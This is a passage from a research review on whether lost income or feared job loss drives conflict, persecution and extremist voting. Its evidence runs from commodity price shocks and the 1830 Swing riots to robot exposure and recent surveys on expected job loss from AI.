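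Ciccone's reason for keeping the weights fixed is convincing, because the method is meant to exclude anything that a coming war might have changed. But the risk of war is small, so even when it changes by almost a third, most countries stay at peace after most price falls. The finding also applies only to farm prices. Price shocks to minerals, metals, oil and gas, which Ciccone combined into one index, mostly had no significant effect on the outbreak of war.

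*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin 2021) combines 46 natural experiments and is the best summary of the wider research. On average, changes in commodity prices had no effect on the likelihood of conflict, but the effects for some commodities were opposite. Higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it, as in Colombia. Higher prices for minerals that people can dig up with simple tools and easily steal also increased conflict. Such mining employs many people, so higher prices should make them less willing to leave work to fight, but the temptation to seize the mines apparently outweighed this effect.

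### Climate and conflict in general

In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 studies of how weather and climate affect conflict and violence, on subjects ranging from assaults to the collapse of ancient civilizations. They found that a shift of one standard deviation toward hotter weather or more extreme rainfall increased violence between individuals by about 4 percent and conflict between groups by about 14 percent.

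In *One Effect to Rule Them All?*, Buhaug and 25 colleagues (2014) criticized a closely related review by Hsiang and Burke for how it selected studies and for pooling results about very different kinds of weather and violence. When they corrected some of these problems, the results were mixed and inconclusive. The pooling matters for the claim about scarcity because hot weather can make people irritable without costing them any money, so a link between heat and assaults reveals little about poverty. A single average effect for heat, drought and flood may be as uninformative as one for coffee and oil prices.

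For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts. The experts agreed that climate had affected organized armed conflict within countries, but their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They ranked climate near the bottom of a list of causes, far behind low economic development, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they come from people who knew the evidence and had taken different sides in the debate. The higher-ranked causes help explain why the same drought leads to fighting in one country and to a relief program in another.

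### Cold summers and the persecution of Jews

Most of these studies concern rebels and governments. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) investigated whether people who lose income turn on a minority. It compared records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews, including massacres and expulsions, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with estimates of growing-season temperatures, since cold summers ruined crops. When the previous five years had been one standard deviation colder than average, the chance of a persecution rose from about 2 percent to between 2.5 and 3 percent.

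Jews could not have caused the cold, so this looks like scapegoating, but their persecutors may also have acted out of self-interest. Jews in many cities lent money, and rulers often protected them in return for heavy taxes. After a bad harvest, debtors had more to gain from driving out their creditors, much as French peasants gained in 1789 by burning the records of what they owed. A ruler who feared a revolt might also have found it easier to give up a minority than to defend it.

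The effect was strongest where the soil was poor and the state was weak. It faded after about 1600, and Anderson and colleagues attribute the long decline in persecutions partly to stronger states and better-connected markets. A city that could buy grain from elsewhere suffered less from a cold summer, and a stronger ruler could protect a minority from a mob. Other things changed in those centuries too, so it is hard to know how much either contributed. A strong state can also organize persecution itself, much more thoroughly than a mob can.

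### Lost income and expected losses

Nearly all of this research measures income that people have already lost, while the claim about fear concerns income they expect to lose. Rain is especially unsuitable for studying fear because farmers could not have known how much would fall the next year, so they had no particular reason to be more afraid before a drought than before a good harvest. As a check on their method, Miguel and colleagues looked for a relationship between next year's rainfall and this year's conflict, and found none. That is reassuring about the method, but it is not evidence against the claim about fear, since farmers could not foresee the rainfall.

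Prices are more promising because, as Ciccone noted in 2011, changes in commodity prices usually last. A Colombian coffee grower who got a low price in 2000 had good reason to expect another in 2001, so either the lost income or the expectation of further losses could have led people to join an armed group. The evidence that lost income leads to violence is firmer for prices than for rain, as we would expect if people respond partly to losses they expect in the future. But researchers also measure world prices more accurately than African rainfall, and this alone could explain the difference.

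Oil discoveries come closer to separating expectation from experience, because people usually learn of a discovery years before production begins. Lei and Michaels (2014), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, found that a giant discovery made internal armed conflict about 5 to 8 percentage points more likely. However, their estimate includes years when the oil was already flowing. A discovery also leads people to expect more wealth to fight over, so the result is evidence about greed for future wealth more than fear of future poverty.

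Futures markets, in which traders agree today on a price for coffee or wheat delivered months later, might allow a better test. If the futures price fell while the current price stayed the same, growers would have lost nothing yet but would have reason to expect a loss. Researchers could then see whether violence increased in the areas that grew the crop. The test would work only if growers followed futures prices or heard about them from someone who did.

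These studies are also limited by where they were done. Miguel and colleagues restricted their work to sub-Saharan Africa because rain did not reliably predict income elsewhere, including in industrial countries. Ciccone's sample contains no rich countries. In Colombia, rural workers could join armed groups that were already recruiting nearby and sometimes paid better than farms. Workers who lose their jobs in rich countries usually have no such group to join.

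## Economic crises, machines and political extremism in industrial countries

People in rich democracies who lose income can vote for a party that blames foreigners or a minority for their troubles. Of the ways people respond to hard times, voting is the easiest to measure, because many countries have election results going back more than a century.

### Financial crises and the far right

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, studied 827 national elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. They could reliably classify parties as far right only from 1919 onward. On average, far-right parties received about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a banking crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after it. With controls for economic growth and inflation, the far-right share grew by roughly 30 percent in the five years after a crisis, for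 example from 6 percent to about 8. Far-left parties made no comparable gain.

Some parties grew much more than this. Norway's Progress Party rose from 3.7 percent of the vote in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, after a banking crisis, and the True Finns rose from 4.1 percent in 2007 to 19.1 percent in 2011. The overall pattern remained when Funke and colleagues left out both the Great Depression and the crisis of 2008. But they defined the far right broadly, and after the Second World War most of the gains went to populists such as the UK Independence Party, not to fascists or neo-Nazis.

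Funke and colleagues also compared banking crises with other recessions, including recessions deeper than the average banking crisis. The table shows the approximate percentage growth in the far-right vote share five years after each kind of downturn began.

| Period | Recession with a banking crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep recession without a banking crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1938 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
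| 1950–2014 | 36 | 9 | 29 (very imprecise) |
| All years | 33 | 8 | 12 |

They concluded that banking crises are politically different from other downturns. The evidence for this is good when banking crises are compared with ordinary recessions since 1950. Between the wars, however, the far right gained after every kind of downturn, and the differences in the first row could be due to chance. The estimate for deep recessions since 1950 is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

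There is better evidence that support for governments differs with the type of crisis. Since 1950, governments have lost votes after banking crises but gained them for a time after other deep recessions. Funke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that voters may excuse a slump that follows an oil shock or a natural disaster, but see a banking crash as the result of greed and bad policy, especially if the government then rescues the banks. If they are right, whom people blame may matter more than how much they lose. Job losses that people could blame on a few AI companies would then be more dangerous politically than equally large losses from a drought.

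On average, the far right's gains peaked about five years after a crisis and were no longer statistically significant after the eighth year. But even temporary gains can do lasting harm, as in Germany, where the Nazis used their temporary popularity to abolish free elections.

The average number of general strikes, violent riots and antigovernment demonstrations also rose, from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to almost 3 after it. But after accounting for long-term trends, Funke and colleagues found that riots increased only after the crises of the 1920s and 1930s. Since 1950, crises have led to more strikes and peaceful demonstrations but almost no additional riots.

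### The Depression and the Nazi vote

In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke asked why the Great Depression helped the far right more in some countries than in others. They found that growth over several years mattered, not just growth at the time of the election. An economy that shrinks by 3 percent a year for four years ends up about 11 percent smaller, and on their account this helps extremists more than a single bad year followed by a recovery. This is some evidence against the idea that people soon lower their expectations and calm down. If they do, it apparently takes longer than the few years between elections.

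The effect was greatest in countries that had recently become democracies, had lost the First World War, or had electoral systems that made it easy for small parties to enter parliament. The same researchers added on the economics website VoxEU that the danger was greater where an extreme right-wing party already existed. The United States had one of the deepest depressions but none of these features, and no large far-right party emerged there. It's hard to tell which feature mattered most because several often occurred together. Germany and Austria, for instance, both lost the war and became republics in 1918.

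Germany's electoral rules probably mattered more early in the Nazis' rise than later. In 1928 the Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote and 12 seats. A 5 percent threshold, like the one West Germany later adopted, would have kept them out of parliament. In 1930 they won 18.3 percent, which was above any ordinary threshold.

King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the Germans whom the Depression hurt most belonged to groups with different interests and voted differently. Unemployed workers tended to turn to the Communists. The Nazis did unusually well among self-employed people such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, who had become poorer but could not be laid off. The Communists wanted to abolish private property and the Nazis promised to protect it, so small shopkeepers had an obvious reason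 to prefer the Nazis.

Historians have often described these shopkeepers as afraid of sinking into the working class. But they had already lost income, and election returns can't show what they feared, so they are not a clear example of people reacting to expected hardship. Even how they voted is partly inferred, because nobody polled German voters at the time. King and colleagues estimated it from results in districts with different mixes of occupations.

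The differences between groups were also smaller than this contrast may suggest. In a passage quoted in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler "normal" in economic context*, King and colleagues write that most social groups swung in the same direction by about the same amount. Religion, however, made a clear difference. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) attributes the Nazis' weaker results in Catholic regions partly to the Church's opposition and partly to its relatively well-funded welfare programs. The welfare explanation would mean that material help made people less open to extremists, but the same Church both provided the help and opposed the Nazis, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

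### Machine breakers

Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites destroyed textile machinery in the Midlands and the north of England. In Yorkshire they included croppers, who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears and attacked the shearing frames that could replace them. Croppers earned good wages, so they had more reason to fear future poverty than to complain of present poverty. In Nottinghamshire, knitters had worked with frames for generations and objected mainly to employers who cut their pay and used the machines to make shoddy stockings. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Machines were not the only cause, since war had disrupted exports and food was expensive.

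The best statistical evidence concerns a later wave of unrest, the Captain Swing riots. They began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from a fictional leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Farm laborers and village craftsmen burned property, attacked officials and smashed threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The army restored order, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though judges commuted most of them.

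Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched farming surveys and the advertisements in 60 regional newspapers for threshing machines, then compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

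This comparison could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, the two kinds of parish had been about equally peaceful.

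The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the simple comparison, each additional machine was associated with nearly 0.4 additional riots, in a period when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate based on soil is about 6.5 riots per machine. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused some 3,900 riots, 900 more than the data contain. The margin of error is wide enough to allow for half that rate, but the excess may also mean that wheat-growing parishes had some other reason to riot in 1830, such as the poor harvest. The newspapers also missed most of the machines, so the effect per machine, counting the missed ones, must have been well below 6.5 riots.

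Some of the link between threshing machines and unrest is almost true by definition, since people can't smash a machine in a parish that has none. But rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, and there were more than 3,000 incidents in all, so most of the unrest took other forms. Voth told the American Economic Association that resistance to technology was not the only cause, and compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match.

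Two circumstances seem to have changed how laborers reacted to the machines:

- **Other jobs.** In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Laborers there could more easily leave for a factory.
- **Common land.** The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep.

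Both results fit the theory of opportunity cost, because people with another source of income had more to lose by rioting. The results are tentative, since the soil-based method did not work well in smaller groups of parishes, so Caprettini and Voth had to rely on the simple comparison.

The rioters were probably reacting both to income they had already lost and to losses they expected. Machines had been spreading for 20 years, so many laborers had already gone through winters without threshing work. But the first riots came in August, months before machines would take that work again. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that in areas with riots, farmers adopted new technology more slowly and inventors patented less for decades afterward. If the riots caused this slowdown, the laborers achieved part of what they wanted, so their violence may have been sensible as well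 as angry.

Caprettini and Voth point out that later automation has usually been more gradual and has affected a smaller part of the workforce. It has also often created skilled jobs, whereas farmers replaced men with horses, women and boys. If AI took away many people's main source of income in the same region within a few years, it would resemble the machines of 1830 more than most twentieth-century technology.

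### Robots and the radical right

In modern Europe, researchers have linked automation to votes more than to riots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply look at people's current jobs, because a man who had lost a factory job to a robot might now be a security guard. They instead estimated which jobs he would probably have had before robots spread, given his personal characteristics and the kinds of work then available. In simplified form, the measure is

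exposure = (p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + …) × R

where p is the chance that a person would have worked in each occupation, a is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is the pace at which the country is adopting robots. Suppose that factory work scores 0.8 for ease of automation and shop work scores 0.2. Someone with an even chance of either job scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.50, before multiplying by R. Someone with a 10 percent chance of factory work scores 0.26. When robots spread, the first person's exposure therefore rises about twice as fast.

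People with greater exposure to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right. In an earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries, so that a country's own politics could not produce the result. They also found that people with greater exposure had a worse view of economic conditions, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

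The measure describes how vulnerable people are to automation, so those with high scores include some who lost their jobs to robots, some who feared losing them and some whom robots never affected. The study is good evidence that automation helped the radical right, but it can't show whether the votes came from lost income or from fear. Stanig also warned, in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that automation is only one of many causes. He suspects that workers turned right partly because of the decline of labor unions, which might once have directed their anger elsewhere.

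Later research has mostly supported the link, but it also shows that automation has a stabilizing effect on some voters. Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer reviewed the field in 2022 and concluded that workers in routine jobs had lost the most from recent technology and were unusually likely to support populist parties. In the same year, Gallego, Kurer and Nikolas Schöll published a study of Britain between 1997 and 2017, which found that workers with middle or high levels of education generally benefited from the spread of computers at work. Those who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. Whether AI has the same effect will depend on how many educated workers gain from it.

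### Income, status or culture

Researchers disagree about why an economic shock would make people vote for a party whose main promise is to reduce immigration. One possibility is that people want their income back and blame immigrants or foreign competitors for losing it. Gallego and Kurer suggest that voters who cannot see how technology is affecting their pay may blame immigrants by mistake.

Other researchers emphasize social status, the respect that people think others give them. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) used surveys from 20 developed democracies and found that people who placed themselves lower in society were more likely to support right-wing populists. Men without a college education had lost status relative to others in many of these countries since the late 1980s. Gidron and Hall see this as compatible with economic explanations, since a man may lose standing both because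 his job pays less and because society has come to value other kinds of people more.

Kurer (2020) argued that workers turn to the populist right because they see themselves losing ground relative to others, not because they have become poor. On this view, the typical supporter is a clerk or machine operator who still has a job but sees the occupation shrinking and other people getting ahead. This explanation is the closest to the claim that fear of scarcity causes conflict, because the clerk may have lost no income. If it is right, payments that replace lost wages might not win these voters back, because they also want to keep a respected place in society.

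A third group, including Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart in *Cultural Backlash* (2019), gives most weight to culture. They argue that many older and less educated voters dislike the spread of liberal values and growing ethnic diversity. An economic shock could then activate attitudes people already held. For example, if two workers lost similar jobs, only the one who already resented immigrants might move to the radical right.

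Anelli and colleagues' results are hard to explain by culture alone, because the link between robots and votes remained when they controlled for hostility to immigrants, perceived threats to status and traditional values. But the effect of automation also depended on these attitudes, as one would expect if shocks activate them. The controls also don't cleanly test the role of status, because if automation changes votes by making people feel that they are losing status, controlling for that feeling removes part of automation's real effect. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure the same people's income, status and attitudes before and after a shock.

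People who lose their jobs may also stop taking part in politics. The classic study is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, leaving most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers became resigned rather than rebellious. Although they had more free time, they read fewer books and newspapers and were less active in clubs and political parties. Anelli and colleagues' finding that exposed workers felt they had little political influence is consistent with this.

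When people who lose their jobs stop voting, an extremist party's share of the vote can rise even if it gains no supporters. If 10 of 100 voters support a far-right party and 20 of the others stay home at the next election, the party's share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. Funke and colleagues' results held when they controlled for turnout, so lower turnout is unlikely to explain most of the far right's gains after banking crises.

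### From extreme views to violence

Almost everyone who votes for an extreme party lives peacefully, so this voting research can't show who will turn to political violence. The best summary of the evidence on that question is *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a review that combines 127 studies from OECD countries. It distinguishes radical attitudes (support for political violence), radical intentions (willingness to take part in it) and radical behavior (taking part in it, including in terrorism). The table shows how strongly several conditions correlate with each. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.05 accounts for 0.25 percent and one of 0.37 for about 14 percent.

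| Condition | Attitudes | Intentions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | −0.04 | −0.03 (may be chance) | No estimate |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.19 |
| Recent job loss | No estimate | No estimate | 0.37 |
| Feeling personally worse treated than others | 0.11 | 0.14 (may be chance) | No estimate |
| Feeling that one's group is worse treated than others | 0.16 | 0.36 | No estimate |
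| Criminal record | 0.29 | No estimate | 0.35 |

Income is almost unrelated to support for violence. Perceived deprivation is more strongly related to it, especially when people think their whole group is suffering. This fits the idea that private disappointment becomes dangerous when people see it as a collective wrong. But radical organizations also teach members that their group is a victim, so this belief may be a result of radicalization as well as a cause. Most of the samples behind the correlation of 0.36 came from research on Islamist radicalization, and the correlation was only 0.22 in studies that did not focus on one ideology. Displaced workers might differ from the people in both sets of studies.

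The figure for recent job loss is much larger than those for poverty or unemployment. This suggests that a sudden fall in position matters more than a low position, as relative deprivation theory would predict. However, the figure rests on only two estimates, and a man with a violent temper or a criminal record may be more likely both to lose his job and to join an extremist group. The correlation for unemployment is 0.29 in European studies but only 0.06 in American ones.

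Political violence remains very rare even among people with a strong risk factor for it. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical views ever act on them violently. If 1 worker in 100,000 would normally commit an act of political violence, and losing a job tripled that risk, then 30 of every million workers who lost their jobs would commit one instead of 10. The additional 20 could do terrible harm, but 999,970 of the million would not attack anyone.

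None of the conditions in the review measures fear of future poverty. The closest is uncertainty, which Wolfowicz and colleagues describe as anxiety before a potentially harmful event. It had correlations of only 0.07 with radical attitudes and 0.05 with radical intentions. The belief that a powerful outside group threatens the survival of one's own group correlated much more strongly, at 0.35 and 0.26. Anxiety may therefore do little to radicalize people unless they also have an enemy to blame, but a general measure of anxiety could easily miss a specific fear about work.

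Studies of terrorists' backgrounds have equally mixed findings on poverty. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite research by Claude Berrebi, who found that 90 percent of a sample of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60 percent of the general population. The economist Alan Krueger found no significant difference in unemployment between another group of terrorists and the public. But several European studies found that violent radicals were more often unemployed or poor. Many terrorists in Western countries had attended university.

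These backgrounds may reflect whom organizations accept more than who volunteers. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has argued that terrorist groups choose the most capable applicants, who tend to have better education and jobs. During a slump, capable people may be more willing to join because they have less to give up. Hard times could then make terrorism more effective even though most of the terrorists were not poor.

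## Surveys and experiments on expected job loss from AI

In most research on automation and voting, workers had begun to lose jobs before anyone asked about their politics. With AI, researchers can come closer to studying the expectation of job loss by itself, because many more people expect AI to destroy jobs than have lost a job to it.

### Jobs lost and jobs feared

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records and found no widespread displacement of workers in the United States by the middle of 2026. But young people in some occupations were falling behind. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the most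 exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they can't say how much of the gap is due to AI. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.

Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. Mehdi and Frenette found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment in Canada generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. In Sweden, young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment of older workers is rising, but Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall drop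 in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. French firms expect moderate job losses over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais, who reported on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies in early 2026.

When hiring slows, a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer has less than she expected, even though she has lost no wages. This is a form of relative deprivation. Unlike a worker laid off when a factory closes, she has no dismissed coworkers to protest with.

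The expectation of loss is far more common. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that in late 2024, 66 percent of people in the United States, Germany and Italy expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 62 percent of people in France think AI puts jobs at risk. People are less pessimistic about their own jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which surveyed Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026, found that 37 percent of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. White-collar workers were more likely to think so (40 percent) than manual and service workers (29 percent), the reverse of what one would expect from earlier machines.

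Such figures depend heavily on the question. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) combined surveys of 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and about 63 percent agreed that AI or robots threatened jobs. Agreement was highest in 2018, at about 84 percent, but that year's survey asked about a family member's job as well as the respondent's own. The 2018 survey also came four years before ChatGPT was released, so people can fear for their work without having seen a capable AI system.

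### Trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) tested whether expecting job loss affects people's politics. The researchers began with a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale, so respondents leaned only slightly toward the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. Those who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views, attitudes to technology and personal characteristics.

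General pessimism could make people distrust both AI and parliament, so the researchers also ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants considered one of two futures, in which AI either replaced human labor or created new jobs. Those who considered the future where AI replaced labor reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. An earlier version of *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* reported the same pattern among 400 Americans.

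The researchers assigned the scenarios at random and nobody's income changed, so this is good evidence that expectation alone can shift political attitudes. It is less clear how much of the shift comes from fear. The study compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so the hopeful scenario may have caused some of the difference by raising trust. Participants may also have been describing how they would feel in the imagined future rather than how they felt about their government that day.

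The experiments did not test why trust fell, and the reason affects what people do next. People who think the government has chosen not to protect workers may vote for a party that promises to replace it, while those who think no government could stop AI may give up on politics altogether, as the unemployed villagers of Marienthal did. The lower willingness to engage suggests the second reaction.

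The researchers recommend telling people that AI's effect on work depends on democratic choices, according to the University of Vienna, where two of them work. This is safer than telling people their jobs are secure, because if that later proved false, it would widen the gap between what workers expected and what they got.

### Messages and petitions

Granulo and colleagues measured a general willingness to take part in politics, while Battiston and colleagues gave people something specific to do. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read one of three statements by a fictional politician, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised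 both kinds of policy.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and why, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among people who had read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign any petition |
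|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilization and polarization. But only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization. The pessimistic statement, the one closest to a fear of scarcity, made people want more government action but did not change their willingness to sign.

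Their claim that political messages reduced support for "extreme" petitions also needs care, since the petitions were extreme only compared with each other. One supported AI and the other supported protection for workers. The optimistic statement reduced support for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, and the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic petition by 3.4 points. These results suggest moderation in a mild dispute about technology policy, but we can't infer from them how people would respond to a radical movement.

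The results of the two sets of experiments appear to conflict. In one, people who imagined AI replacing workers were less willing to engage than people who imagined it creating jobs, while in the other, the hopeful message made people less willing to sign. This may be because the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers. People who expect a loss may withdraw unless somebody offers a remedy. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same gloomy forecast and only half of them a promise of protection.

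Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. The statements did not significantly change how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs, so the experiment tested the effect of political talk about the economy more than that of personal fear.

### AI as a party issue

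When Battiston and colleagues ran their survey, parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI. The researchers suggest that politicians were waiting because nobody yet knew which voters would gain and which would lose. AI has since become more prominent in politics, but it is still a small part of it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of speeches that dealt with AI grew from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those that linked AI to work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplied together, these figures imply that speeches linking AI to work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent.

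In October 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new AI data centers. Their position is typical of the radical left. When radical-left politicians took a clear view in speeches on how AI would affect work, they called it a threat about nine times in ten. Social democrats called it a threat about as often as an opportunity.

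Radical-right politicians have so far spoken favorably of AI, even though workers exposed to robots have been more likely to support their parties. They talk about AI much as conservatives and liberals do, and at least 80 percent of their clear assessments mention opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg think this reflects the parties' usual concern with national strength and falling behind.

Few parties offer money to people who lose their jobs. Of the responses to AI that speakers proposed, 55 percent were about adopting or investing in it, 22 percent about regulating it, 21 percent about training and only 2 percent about compensation such as unemployment insurance. Workers who expect to lose income can find politicians, mainly on the left, who want to restrain AI, but hardly any who discuss replacing their wages.

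This makes it less likely that a party will soon organize displaced workers against AI itself, but it is weaker evidence that those workers will not turn on outsiders. A radical-right party could benefit from job losses by blaming immigrants without mentioning AI, and a count of speeches about AI would not capture this.

### Fear for other people

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested what happens when people use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023, they gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

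Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and less likely to want the government to limit it, and did not make them more afraid for their own jobs. They also became more supportive of progressive social policies, such as help for people out of work, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. This explanation needs a separate test because the researchers did not register it in advance. They had registered the opposite prediction, that fear for one's own job would drive the results.

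Participants also had reason to be confident. They already had ChatGPT accounts when most people had never used such a system, and ChatGPT in 2023 could do much less office work without help than current systems can. People who watched an AI agent complete a whole day of their work might be more frightened.

An experiment by Battiston and colleagues came closer to this. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This affected their support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People may favor a safety net when they think about other workers, but prefer to protect their own occupation when they think about that. The two experiments used different methods, however, so the difference between their results only hints at this.

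### What work is worth apart from pay

If people were afraid only of losing income, a guaranteed income should calm them. Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, tested how far this is true in the survey of 8,234 working-age adults, which Google DeepMind supported. People with jobs rated how much they valued pay and benefits, purpose and learning, company, and status, and Jacobs sorted those with clear priorities into four groups. The survey also asked whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising to 120 percent, and what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income.

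| Main motive for working | Share of workers | Would refuse even 120% of salary | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and learning | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Company | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

About three-quarters of workers would quit in exchange for their full salary, and one in five would refuse even 120 percent of it. People with high and low incomes refused at about the same rate. The motive groups are less distinct than the table suggests, because when someone rated two or three motives equally high, Jacobs put them in the group for the rarer one. Many workers outside the pay group therefore value pay as highly as the motive they were assigned.

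Workers motivated by status were willing to quit their jobs for the least money. This is surprising if loss of status drives workers harmed by automation to the populist right. But many of these workers said they would use the income to look for another job or start a business, so they may have seen the offer as a chance to raise their status. The question was about choosing to quit, and being replaced by a machine might feel very different. The offer would also be much less appealing if AI also made the next job hard to find.

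In Britain, the survey also asked whether the political and economic system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were more likely to say it is, especially those motivated by status or purpose, but workers who thought AI likely to replace their own job were not clearly more likely to say so. Expecting to lose one's own job also had no significant link with support for right-wing or populist parties in the four countries.

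Many people who expect AI to replace their job do not seem to expect hardship. Among them, 54 percent of those motivated by status thought AI would make work more available in their industry, compared with 44 percent of those motivated by purpose and 23 percent of those motivated by pay. The share of people who fear becoming poorer is therefore probably smaller than the 37 percent who think AI may replace them.

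Jacobs stresses that these are correlations. People who already think the system is rigged may expect its owners to use AI against workers. But the difference between the results for one's own job and for one's industry resembles a finding in research on radicalization, that group grievances predict it better than personal ones. It also fits the British experiment, which changed people's politics but not their sense of personal risk. If this pattern holds, a forecast that an entire profession will disappear could be politically more dangerous than a forecast of the same number of job losses scattered across the economy.

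### Immigration as a response to AI

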